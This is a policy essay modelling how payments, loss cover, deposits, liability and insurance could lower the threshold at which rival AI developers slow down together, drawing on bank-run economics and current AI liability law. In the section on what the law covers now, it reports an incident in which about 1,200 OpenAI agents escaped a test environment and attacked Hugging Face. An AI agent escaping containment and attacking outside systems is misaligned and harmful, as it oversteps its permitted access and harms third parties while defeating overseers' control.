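The government offers 0.97 to anyone who invests, but they must pay back 1.1 if the investment succeeds. An investor who is more than 88% sure of success turns the offer down, because they would probably have to pay back more than they received. An investor who puts the chance of success below 20% doesn't invest even with the subsidy. Only investors between these two levels accept the offer. Their willingness to invest reassures everybody else, and the point at which people invest falls from 0.8 to 0.2. As investors' private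 readings become more precise, the number who accept shrinks towards zero, and so does the expected cost.

An ordinary guarantee could also lower the threshold to 0.2, but every investor would accept it, which is expensive if the government has to keep money in reserve for all of them. It also creates moral hazard for every investor, whereas the voluntary scheme limits it to the few who join. The published version, *Intervention with Screening in Panic‐Based Runs* (Shen and Zou, 2024), found that such a scheme is as effective as government guarantees at preventing runs and cheaper to carry out.

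In the slowing model, a sponsor could pay 5 to a developer that slows and later charge it 6 times the share of other developers that slowed. The developer gains 5 from the deal if it slows alone, gains 2 if half of the others also slow, and loses 1 if they all do. The threshold is again 3, because a developer at the threshold expects half of the others to slow and so expects to gain 2 from the deal. A developer that expects more than five-sixths of the others to slow would expect to lose money on the deal, so it declines the offer and slows anyway. But with only a handful of companies, "a few wavering developers" might mean one large company, which might be expensive to pay.

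The sponsor must also be able to see who has acted. Shen and Zou rule out using their scheme against currency attacks because governments can't easily trace who is selling. A sponsor would have the same trouble with developers that hadn't let evaluators in. *Coordinating Development Under Political Risk* adapts the scheme to foreign investment, proposing a programme that guarantees investors a specified payoff and claws back any profit above it. A sponsor might similarly guarantee an AI developer a year's revenue and keep any excess.

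### Proposals for AI developers

The proposals for AI mostly involve sharing profits or benefits, and they weren't designed to pay developers for slowing down. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits they could earn only through breakthroughs that transform the economy.

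A clause like this makes winning the race less valuable, so a developer loses less by falling behind. If a developer's entire cost of 10 for slowing alone came from losing its chance at such profits, promising away 40% of them would reduce the cost to 6 and the threshold to 3. But some of the cost comes from losing customers and staff long before anyone earns a windfall, and the clause wouldn't reduce that part.

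Companies also need a reason to sign. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to a model of AI competition and finds that companies benefit from joining in a wide range of scenarios. In the model, companies join more often when competition is more dangerous, and they rarely want to leave after learning how capable their rivals are. This is encouraging but theoretical, and it doesn't settle whether shareholders would agree to give up so much.

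Cross-shareholdings would work more like loss cover. If a developer that slows owns 20% of every rival, and those rivals take all the business it loses, it gets back about a fifth of its loss through its shares. To match a loss cover of 40%, it would need a stake of about 40% in each rival. Five developers can't all hold that much of one another, so mutual stakes alone couldn't bring the threshold down to 3.

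A stake in a rival also compensates only the company that holds it. Court filings in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic. That stake would offset some of Google's losses if it slowed down and Anthropic got ahead, but it wouldn't compensate Anthropic for slowing down while Google got ahead. American merger law also restricts stakes between rivals when they may substantially reduce competition.

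Governments could reserve public contracts for developers that slow. Suppose the slowing developers share equally a fixed pot of contracts worth 4.4 in total profit. A developer that slows alone gets all of it, and if all five slow, each gets about 0.9. A developer at the threshold expects to receive 2 on average, so the threshold is 3. The pot costs less than half as much as flat payments that total 10 when everyone slows, because each developer's share is largest when few others slow, which is when it needs the money most.

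A sponsor could also compensate a developer with computing capacity, but the developer could use it to race later. The sponsor could limit its use to running existing models or doing safety research, and evaluators would have to check that the developer complied.

Two treaty proposals include similar incentives for countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions if stronger incentives are needed. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to share AI resources and technology with countries that aren't at the frontier. Such sharing might persuade those countries to join, but it is less likely to persuade frontier developers, which have the most to lose by slowing down.

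### Rewards in models of the race

Researchers have also studied whether rewards or penalties make developers in a race behave more safely. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled pairs of developers competing for a large prize. Safe developers pay for precautions and move more slowly, while unsafe ones move faster but risk a disaster in which they lose everything. Over time, developers copy those who do better.

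In the model, if unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large, unsafe behaviour spreads when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, even though everyone would be better off if all developers were safe. Above that range, developers choose safety without any incentive. Below it, unsafe development is better for the group as well.

In a model by Han and colleagues, safe developers could give up some of their own speed to slow an unsafe rival or help a safe one move faster. Penalties could slow unsafe developers but could also hold back useful innovation. Rewards avoided that problem, and in several scenarios they made development both safer and faster. But these rewards, such as staff and shared knowledge, speed careful developers up. They could help a developer finish its safeguards sooner, but the result doesn't show that paying developers to hold back would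 work. An earlier model in *To regulate or not* (2019) instead used a simple penalty, in which unsafe developers might be found out and earn nothing that round.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a two-player game by Domingos and Han that shows why a payment for slowing might have to be large. In each round, an unsafe developer earns 1.4 more than a safe one, whatever its rival does, and makes 1.5 steps of progress instead of 1. A payment of 1.4 a round would cancel the immediate advantage, but the unsafe developer would still progress faster towards the prize.

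Fear of falling behind seems to matter in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were much more likely to act unsafely if their rival had done so in the previous round. Raising the maximum risk of disaster to 60% or 90% made no statistically clear difference. If companies behave similarly, compensating them for lost ground could change their behaviour more than further warnings about the danger. But the participants were playing a simple game, and nobody offered them compensation for falling behind.

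### Who could pay

The largest AI developers have revenues of tens of billions of dollars a year. Suppose each of five developers has annual revenue of $50 billion, and that slowing alone for a few months would cost it 10% of that, or $5 billion. This is a guess to show the scale, and the $5 billion replaces the 10 in the model. Lowering the threshold as far as before would take flat payments of $1 billion per developer, or $5 billion if all five slowed. Loss cover of 40% would probably cost the sponsor nothing, but it would need $3 billion in reserve for the worst case, in which two or three developers slow.

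The loss could also be much larger than a year's missing revenue. If a company is worth $1 trillion and slowing alone permanently reduces its value by 5%, it loses $50 billion, which makes all of these sums ten times as large. The reserve for loss cover would then be $30 billion, more than most foundations could promise. Governments do spend on this scale. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for semiconductor manufacturing. But that money paid for new factories, and voters may be less willing to pay companies for AI models they haven't built.

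Donors may hesitate too. In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered not to extract the oil under part of Yasuní National Park if other countries paid $3.6 billion, about half of what the oil was expected to earn. By the time he abandoned the plan in 2013, Ecuador had received only about $13 million.

Developers could fund a scheme themselves with deposits. Each of the five would put 0.9 into a shared pot, or about $440 million if slowing alone costs a developer $5 billion. Those that slowed would divide the pot equally, and if nobody slowed, it would go to charity. The incentive is the same as with the pot of public contracts, so the threshold is again 3. If everyone slows, each developer gets its deposit back and the scheme costs only the interest.

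However, a developer that intends to race has no reason to pay the deposit unless a government requires it. A private scheme would also carry a legal risk. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that a drug company can break antitrust law by paying a rival to delay a cheaper generic version. A court could see payments between AI developers to delay their models as similar.

### How to measure a lost lead

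Covering a developer's losses requires knowing how much it lost by slowing down, which is hard to observe. Comparing its revenue with its own forecast would encourage it to inflate the forecast. The share price is no better guide, since Anthropic's rose on the day Amodei described its delay. A gap in benchmark scores would be closer to what the developer fears losing, but the size of the gap depends on which benchmarks are used, and a company could hold back its best results to claim more compensation.

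The sponsor could avoid measuring the loss by fixing the payments in advance. Some earthquake insurance works like this, paying a set amount if the earthquake exceeds a certain magnitude. Under the 40% cover, a slowing developer would receive 4 if none of its four competitors slowed, 3 if one did, 2 if two did, 1 if three did, and nothing if all four did. Evaluators would only have to confirm which companies had slowed.

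The sponsor still has to estimate how much slowing down alone would cost a developer before setting these amounts. Developers know the most about this cost but would have a strong incentive to exaggerate it. If the estimate is too low, the threshold stays higher than intended, and if it is too high, developers may profit from slowing down alone.

### Would payment reward the fastest racers?

One objection is that companies that raced to build dangerous AI would now be paid to stop, and others might race to the frontier to qualify. A similar problem arose under the Kyoto Protocol, which let factories earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas produced as waste. Some factories produced more of the gas so they could be paid to destroy it.

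The objection is strongest against flat payments. If only frontier developers qualify and reaching the frontier costs a smaller company 1.5 more than it would earn there, a payment of 2 makes it worth trying. Loss cover gives the company much less reason to try, because a developer that expects everybody to slow expects to receive nothing. Partial cover also leaves a developer that slows alone worse off than if it had never had to slow.

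Payments for cancelled plans would be especially easy to abuse, because a company could invent a training run and ask for money to delay it. A sponsor could instead base payments on each company's position on a date before the scheme's announcement, although companies that expected such a scheme might already have sped up.

Paying the developers that matter most to the others makes the unfairness worse, because the leader may be the cheapest to persuade. The sponsor can avoid favouring the leader by paying every developer the same amount, but in the example where slowing down alone costs a developer 8 or 12, this costs 20% more than paying only the low-cost group. Even then, public money goes to rich companies for not doing something dangerous. Compulsory deposits avoid this because the developers that keep racing pay the ones that slow down.

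## Liability for developers who continue

Liability also charges the developers that keep racing, but the money goes to the people their systems harm, so the scheme needs no sponsor. Suppose a developer that continues expects to owe D more in damages than if it had slowed. The gain from slowing becomes θ + D − c(1 − l), and the threshold is

θ* = c/2 − D.

With c = 10, a D of 2 lowers the threshold from 5 to 3, just as a flat payment of 2 does. If a developer can pay only half of what it would owe, its effective D is 1 and its threshold is 4. Developers that can't pay in full also make the others more hesitant to slow down. If half of the developers can pay in full and the rest can pay only half, the threshold is 3.5 for all of them, because even the solvent ones can't count on as many others slowing.

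Setting D to 6 would lower the threshold to −1, as a flat payment of 6 would. A payment that large was too generous, but liability of that size may be right because the value of slowing, θ, counts only what developers gain, and most of the people an AI system might harm aren't developers.

### When courts look at what the industry does

Tort law lets people sue over harm others have done them. The victim usually has to show negligence, meaning that the defendant didn't take reasonable care, and courts often judge care partly by what others in the same business do. So a developer that continues looks reckless if nearly all the others have slowed, even though the same conduct would look normal if none had.

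Suppose the expected liability is therefore D × l, with D = 4. A developer at the threshold expects half of the others to slow, so it expects to owe 2 for continuing, and the threshold is again

θ* = (c − D)/2 = 3.

The two rules differ if everybody knows θ:

| Liability for continuing | Threshold with private readings | Both outcomes stable if all know θ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | θ from 0 to 10 |
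| Fixed at 2 | 3 | θ from −2 to 8 |
| Rises with the share slowing, up to 4 | 3 | θ from −4 to 10 |

At θ = 9, a fixed liability of 2 makes slowing worthwhile even for a developer that slows alone. Under the rule based on industry practice, a developer whose rivals all continue owes nothing for continuing, so "nobody slows" remains stable. This rule also makes it easier for a public reading to replace the single threshold with multiple equilibria. When private errors have a standard deviation of 1, this happens if the public reading's standard deviation is below about 2.04, compared with 1.74 without liability.

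The same rule does have one advantage over loss cover, in that it can cancel the extra gain from racing alone when all the others slow. If that gain is 4, as in the earlier variant, a liability that rises to 4 cancels it exactly.

American courts don't leave the standard of care entirely to the industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could likewise decide that every developer should have slowed, but a developer choosing today can't be confident that one will.

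### Which rules single out continuing

A developer that slows still has products in use and can still be sued. Only the difference between what it would owe in the two cases affects its choice. Suppose a developer's systems would cause other people expected harm of 5 if it continues and 3 if it slows:

| Legal rule | Owed if it continues | Owed if it slows | Difference (D) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
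| Strict liability | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligence, if reasonable care includes slowing | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligence, if it doesn't | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Safe harbour open to all developers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Strict liability, with a safe harbour only for those that slow | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay by Touro University law professor Gabriel Weil, gives the examples of a company that blasts with dynamite and a neighbour who keeps a tiger. Weil thinks strict liability should also apply to frontier AI development, as an abnormally dangerous activity. A court would then have to find only that the developer's system caused the harm, without deciding whether a careful developer would have slowed down.

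Negligence makes that decision unavoidable. In the second row, the developer pays 2 rather than 5 because a victim normally has to show that the carelessness caused the harm, and slowing down would have prevented only 2 of that harm. The third row may be more realistic because, as Steven Shavell pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), negligence is better at controlling how carefully people do something than how much of it they do. A careful driver isn't negligent for driving every day. Similarly, a court might examine a developer's tests and safeguards without asking whether it should have trained its next model so soon.

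Often several parties contribute to a harm. *Where We Are Headed Part II* imagines a start-up that builds a sales agent on a frontier model and sells it to a struggling company. The company tells the agent to be more aggressive, and the agent defames competitors. Nobody disputes that the victims can sue, but who should pay is contentious. Under fault-based apportionment, each party pays for its share of the blame. If a jury put a quarter of the blame on the model's developer, a D of 2 would fall to 0.5 and the threshold would be 4.5. Under joint and several liability, the victims could collect the full amount from the developer, the start-up or the company, and they would probably choose the developer because it has the most money.

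A safe harbour protects a company from lawsuits if it meets some condition, such as passing an audit. If racing developers can meet the condition as easily as slow ones, the safe harbour removes the reason liability gives them to slow down. A safe harbour only for slow developers would be very effective at getting developers to slow down, but people harmed by those developers' systems would get nothing, and the developers would have less reason to be careful in other ways.

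### Harm too large to pay for

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to take care and too much reason to take up dangerous activities, because bankruptcy limits what they can lose. Weil's Noema essay applies this to an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American agencies use when they weigh the costs of safety rules, the damages would be $10 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion would be bankrupt long before that, so it would have no financial reason to care whether the toll was one million or two. Liability couldn't be enforced at all if AI killed everybody, since nobody would be left to sue.

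Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios like these. He proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe when they cause a smaller accident that they can pay for. They would pay this charge as punitive damages, on top of compensation.

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs $100 million, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million, but no court could collect $1 trillion afterwards. If a court instead adds $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer faces the same expected cost of $100 million without a catastrophe having to happen first. A developer whose limited assets had kept its D at 1 could then face the full D of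 2.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, names two obstacles in current law. Victims have to prove negligence, and punitive damages are hard to get because courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is a hundred times the compensation. At nine times, the developer would expect to pay only $9 million for a risk of $100 million.

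The size of the award also depends on a probability that experts dispute. If the jury believed the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000, the award would rise from $10 billion to $100 billion.

In a reply about the same proposal, Weil also concedes that developers might work to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and do little about the catastrophic risk. Fewer small accidents would also mean fewer warnings for everybody else. He therefore wants the formula to give heavy weight to kinds of accident whose prevention also does much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. A developer would then owe far more for an AI agent that escapes from a test environment than for a chatbot that libels somebody, even if both did the same damage. This is a sensible correction, but a court would have to estimate yet another number that nobody has measured.

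### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

A developer that must carry insurance can promise victims more compensation than its own assets would cover, and it pays the premium before any disaster happens. In a talk at Harvard College (2026), Weil combined strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. If insurers charged developers 2 more for continuing than for slowing, the threshold would be 3 even if any harm was years away.

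That requires insurers to know who has slowed. Shavell found in a 2005 paper that compulsory insurance makes customers more careful if insurers can observe how much care they take and price accordingly. If insurers can't, it may make customers less careful, because the insurer pays for the accidents. An insurer of AI developers would want the kind of access embedded evaluators have.

The usual precedent is American nuclear power. Utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry private cover, directed claims to them and provided government backing for larger losses. The private cover was initially $50 to 65 million, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), and is now about $500 million per site. If an accident exceeded that cover, the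 operators of all American reactors would share the further cost, with a limit of more than $150 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion.

Insurers work hard to price the risk at each nuclear reactor site, and the business has been profitable. But their policies have limits, so they have never had to price the worst accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the law also caps the industry's total liability at the insurance available. Congress wanted reactors built, and the cap helped by relieving operators of the largest losses. A similar cap for AI would make it cheaper for developers to continue, unless it came with premiums high enough to offset the savings.

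Sharing losses has mixed effects too. If five AI developers split all damages equally, each would pay for only a fifth of the extra harm from its own racing. A D of 2 would fall to 0.4, and the threshold would rise to 4.6. But each developer would also pay for its rivals' accidents, so it would want them to slow. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes a similar incentive among nuclear operators. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at any plant threatened every operator.

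AI developers may struggle to get liability insurance at all. A commentary published by the National Education Policy Center reports that the insurers AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to exclude liability for products that incorporate AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident. If no insurer will sell a policy, a law requiring one would effectively ban developers that can't set aside the money themselves. The government could sell the insurance instead, but it would face political pressure to keep premiums low.

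### What the law covers now

American courts already hear claims against AI companies under ordinary tort law. Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, probably doesn't protect AI companies, because a chatbot's maker helps produce its output. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) describes this as the general view. It also reports suits over defamation and wrongful death, one of which has ended in a settlement. Separately, a woman is suing xAI because its chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images. Her claims include defective design and negligence (Barnes & Thornburg, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, 2026).

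These suits may make chatbots safer, but they hardly affect a developer's decision to slow down. A developer that delays its next model still sells the same chatbots, so it expects to owe about as much as before.

Another gap is that product liability generally covers products a company supplies to others, whereas the danger from AI that speeds up AI research begins inside the company. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were running an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight. A victim of such a model would probably have to prove negligence or rely on the law against hacking.

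California came close to protecting developers that pass an audit from liability. The first AI version of the bill SB 813 offered civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a state-approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* analysis (2025). Under a later version, courts would only have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators then dropped that presumption too. The law Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). Audits remain voluntary, and failing to meet one of the new standards doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

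BSA, a software industry group, objected that the law could turn voluntary audits into "a de facto expectation" in court. Liability based on industry practice would have this effect, because a developer without an audit looks careless once most others have one. How much this would slow developers depends on what auditors check. Auditing a company's internal controls reveals little about its speed, but auditors who checked whether safety work had kept up with capabilities could expose a developer that raced.

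Other states are still debating the basic rule. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills on liability for AI catastrophes, as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect, and a developer couldn't defend itself by claiming the model had acted on its own. Strict liability would target the decision to continue more directly than negligence does. But developers are least likely to be able to pay for harm when it is catastrophic, so the rule would need insurance or Weil's punitive damages to have its full effect.

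The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers AI software that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Makers are liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. The directive doesn't cover most internal use, and a model isn't defective just because its developer built it quickly. The European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

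### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several kinds of liability, but none had become law by the start of December 2026. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems. One ground for a claim is that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative design, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. To argue on this ground that a developer should have slowed down, a victim would have to persuade a court that a slower schedule counts as a design. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would go further by adding strict liability and by making a developer and the business using its system jointly and severally liable when both contributed to the harm.

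After the summer's hacking incidents, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed making developers criminally and civilly liable if they fail to put reasonable safeguards on agents that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Under such a rule, a developer's own evidence that its agents could hack can be used against it. That could discourage companies from measuring dangerous capabilities, though under the "had reason to know" standard they could still be liable if they didn't. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that Hawley also rejects an antitrust exemption for AI companies. He would therefore make continuing more expensive without making it easier for rivals to slow down together.

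Three other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block unsafe releases and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan drafted the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

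Most American tort law comes from the states, so liability depends heavily on whether federal law overrides state law, which lawyers call preemption. The Great American AI Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released as a draft in June, would have blocked for three years state laws on how developers build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would have spared laws of general application, such as consumer protection. That exemption seems to cover ordinary negligence law but not a strict liability law written for frontier developers. But LawAI, a legal research institute, found little case law on what "generally applicable" would mean for AI and expected the question to take years to settle (*AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, 2025).

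Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption made it worse than nothing as written. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has since been reworking the safety part, the FRONTIER Act, to override only weaker state laws. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which probably helps her version.

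### Regulation alongside lawsuits

In his November essay, Amodei wants to leave states free to go further than federal law. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, he also argues that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. He says complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect them from lawsuits, but he disagrees with people who think liability alone can ensure safety.

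Earlier that month, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reported that Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those aren't tort laws, so the draft doesn't contradict what Amodei wrote about lawsuits, but it is harder to reconcile with leaving states free to go further.

Reasonable care and division by fault are also the doctrines that distinguish least between developers that slow down and those that continue. By themselves, they might leave the threshold at 5. Amodei's proposed regulation could change that. In many American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. If Congress required the 60-to-90-day wait he suggests, a developer that skipped it could hardly claim to have been careful. Even without such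 a law, Anthropic's voluntary delay might help a victim argue that slowing down was practical.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on people who have no say in them. It also doesn't require a regulator to know in advance which precautions will work.

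*Be It Enacted* would rely on courts in another way. A federal law would preempt state AI rules and leave people to sue for actual harm under the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, opposes broad preemption and any immunity for AI companies like the one Section 230 gave online platforms. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on preemption and tort law, and thinks liability is vital but "cannot do the job on its own" because the incentives don't line up.

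Amodei and Mowshowitz have the better case on slowing. Liability gives developers a reason to prevent accidents they could have to pay for, and it doesn't require rivals to agree. But without a rule that defines slowing, most existing liability doctrines barely distinguish a developer that slows from one that doesn't.

### Late, indirect and foreign harm

Delay weakens even a good liability rule. If a company discounts the future at 15% a year, a liability of 2 that it expects to pay in five years is worth about 1 today, so the threshold is 4 instead of 3. Because lawsuits take years, the executives who decide to continue may have left by the time a court rules. AI that speeds up AI research could also change the situation completely while a case is still on appeal.

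Causation is harder to fix. If a developer's agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the records may show whose agent it was. But racing also does harm by pushing other developers to hurry. If a rival skips a safety test to keep up and its model then hurts somebody, the victim can sue the rival but has little chance of winning a case against the developer it was trying to keep up with. D therefore leaves out much of the danger of racing, even under strict liability.

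Foreign developers may be out of reach. An American court can rule against a Chinese company, but it can't easily collect if the company has no American assets. The European directive partly solves this by letting victims sue the importer or the maker's representative in the EU, but that doesn't help if the dangerous model is running in a laboratory in another country. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* warns that if American developers paused and Chinese ones didn't, the risk might come from Chinese models instead. A developer that no court can reach has a D of zero, and by continuing it also puts the developers that courts can reach at a greater disadvantage if they slow down.

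## When partial backstops fail

Developers that no court can reach also weaken a backstop, but a partial backstop can fail even when courts can reach every developer. A sponsor that covers 40% of the competitive loss lowers the threshold for slowing from 5 to 3, so its promise changes what developers do only if the value of slowing, θ, is between 3 and 5. At θ = 2 they all continue with or without the cover, and at θ = 6 they would all have slowed anyway.

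### When the danger falls outside the range

The range also limits how much time a backstop can gain. Suppose θ doubles every six months as AI speeds up AI research. It then rises from 3 to 5 in about 4.4 months, so 40% cover brings the slowdown forward by that much. If θ doubles every three months, the same cover gains only about 2.2 months. If θ jumps from 2 to 6 when a new model arrives, the cover gains no time.

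Partial support can be too small to help, as it was in Argentina in 2001. The IMF agreed in August to lend the country another $8 billion, but depositors kept withdrawing their money, and the government defaulted in December. Many economists think Argentina couldn't have repaid its debts even if every lender had stayed. If so, a somewhat larger loan would only have delayed the default.

For developers, more compensation does widen the range of θ in which they slow down. At θ = 1, covering more than 80% of their losses is enough. When θ is below zero, no amount of loss cover works, and only flat payments or liability could make them slow down.

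### When developers already expect a race

The threshold of 3 assumes that developers rely on private readings and that one at the threshold has no idea how many others will slow. If everyone knows θ and has watched everyone else race for years, each developer may be sure that the rest will continue. Cover then has to make slowing worthwhile for a developer that does it alone, which takes much more money:

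| Value of slowing (θ) | Cover needed with private readings | Cover needed if all expect a race |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% |
| 1 | 80% | 90% |

Cover has to be slightly above each figure. At θ = 4, 40% cover is twice what developers need in one case and too little in the other.

A partial backstop makes the race easier to stop even when it is too small to stop it alone. Without cover, a developer at θ = 4 slows only if it expects more than 60% of the others to slow. With 40% cover, that threshold falls to just over a third. If there are five developers, each then needs to count on two competitors slowing instead of three. A sponsor that couldn't afford 60% cover might therefore do better to offer 40% and put its remaining effort into getting two developers to commit first.

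Loss cover also makes public information less likely to bring back multiple equilibria. If private errors have a standard deviation of 1, the single threshold remains as long as the public reading's standard deviation is at least about 1.37, compared with 1.74 without cover. When a sponsor bears part of the loss, developers care less about what the others do, so shared information about θ is less likely to lock them into a race.

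### Partial insurance in laboratory bank runs

Deposit insurance is the most familiar partial backstop, and economists have tested it in the laboratory. *Self-fulfilling bank panics* (Madiès, 2001) describes a basic version of the experiment, without insurance. In each of 30 rounds, 80 participants in eight groups of ten chose at the same time whether to withdraw their deposits early or late. Early withdrawal paid 40 and late withdrawal paid 45, but the bank could pay only three people early. If more than three tried, the first three got 40 and everybody else got nothing.

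All but one of the groups ended these 30 rounds in a strong panic. The ten participants rarely all ran at once. More often, enough ran to bring down the bank while the others waited.

The study *Coassurance des dépôts et panique bancaire* (Madiès, 2001) found that insuring 75% of deposits didn't prevent runs or make them rarer than having no insurance. Cutting the cover from 75% to 25% made participants significantly more likely to panic, especially if their previous session had ended in a panic. The published article, *An Experimental Exploration of Self-Fulfilling Banking Panics* (Madiès, 2006), concludes that only full cover prevents panics effectively.

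Cover of 75% is too little partly because running is still the best response to a run. Suppose insurance in the basic game pays 30, or 75% of 40, to anyone the bank can't pay. If all ten participants run, each has a 30% chance of getting 40 and otherwise gets 30, for an average of 33. Someone who waits while the others run gets only 30. A participant who has no idea what the others will do, and so treats every number of early withdrawals as equally likely, expects about 36 whether they run or wait. With 25% cover, that participant expects 29 from running and 24 from waiting.

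Schotter and Yorulmazer (2009), in *On the dynamics and severity of bank runs*, found more encouraging results. In their experiments a crisis developed over time, and participants could learn about it before deciding whether to withdraw. Even limited deposit insurance made runs less severe, as did the presence of insiders who knew the bank's quality. Participants were also more willing to leave their money in when they expected to learn more as the crisis went on.

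These results are compatible, because Madiès looked at whether a run happened and Schotter and Yorulmazer at how bad it was. *Depositors' Behaviour in Times of Mass Deposit Withdrawals* (Kiss, 2018), a survey of field and laboratory evidence, likewise concludes that deposit insurance makes runs less likely but doesn't eliminate them. If this carries over to AI, partial cover might fail to keep developers in a slowdown but still make them abandon it more gradually, which would allow time to repair it.

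Madiès' percentages don't carry over to AI developers. His participants risked losing eight times what they could gain (40 against 5). A developer at θ = 4 risks losing 1.5 times what it could gain (6 overall if it slows alone, against 4 if everyone slows), so it can accept a larger uncovered loss than a depositor can.

More generally, Dufwenberg (2013) argues in *Banking on Experiments?* that experiments can test a single idea, such as the claim that healthy banks can suffer runs. But real crises involve managers, employees, customers and governments with many different motives, and Dufwenberg doubts that any experiment could show what would have happened under another policy. The same problem applies to AI developers, which also answer to lawyers and shareholders.

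### Developers that never slow

Outsiders are developers that no pledge, payment or rule reaches. If they make up a fifth of all developers, the share slowing can't exceed 80%. A developer at the threshold then expects 40% of all developers to slow instead of 50%, and its expected loss rises from 5 to 6. In general, if a fraction o of developers are outsiders, the threshold for the rest is

θ* = c(1 + o)/2.

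Outsiders also make both a backstop and a conditional pledge less effective:

| | No outsiders | 20% outsiders | 40% outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold without help | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Threshold with 40% loss cover | 3 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Cost of that cover per slowing developer, if all the others slow | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Threshold with a pledge that takes effect at 40% | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Highest trigger that can ever be met | 100% | 80% | 60% |

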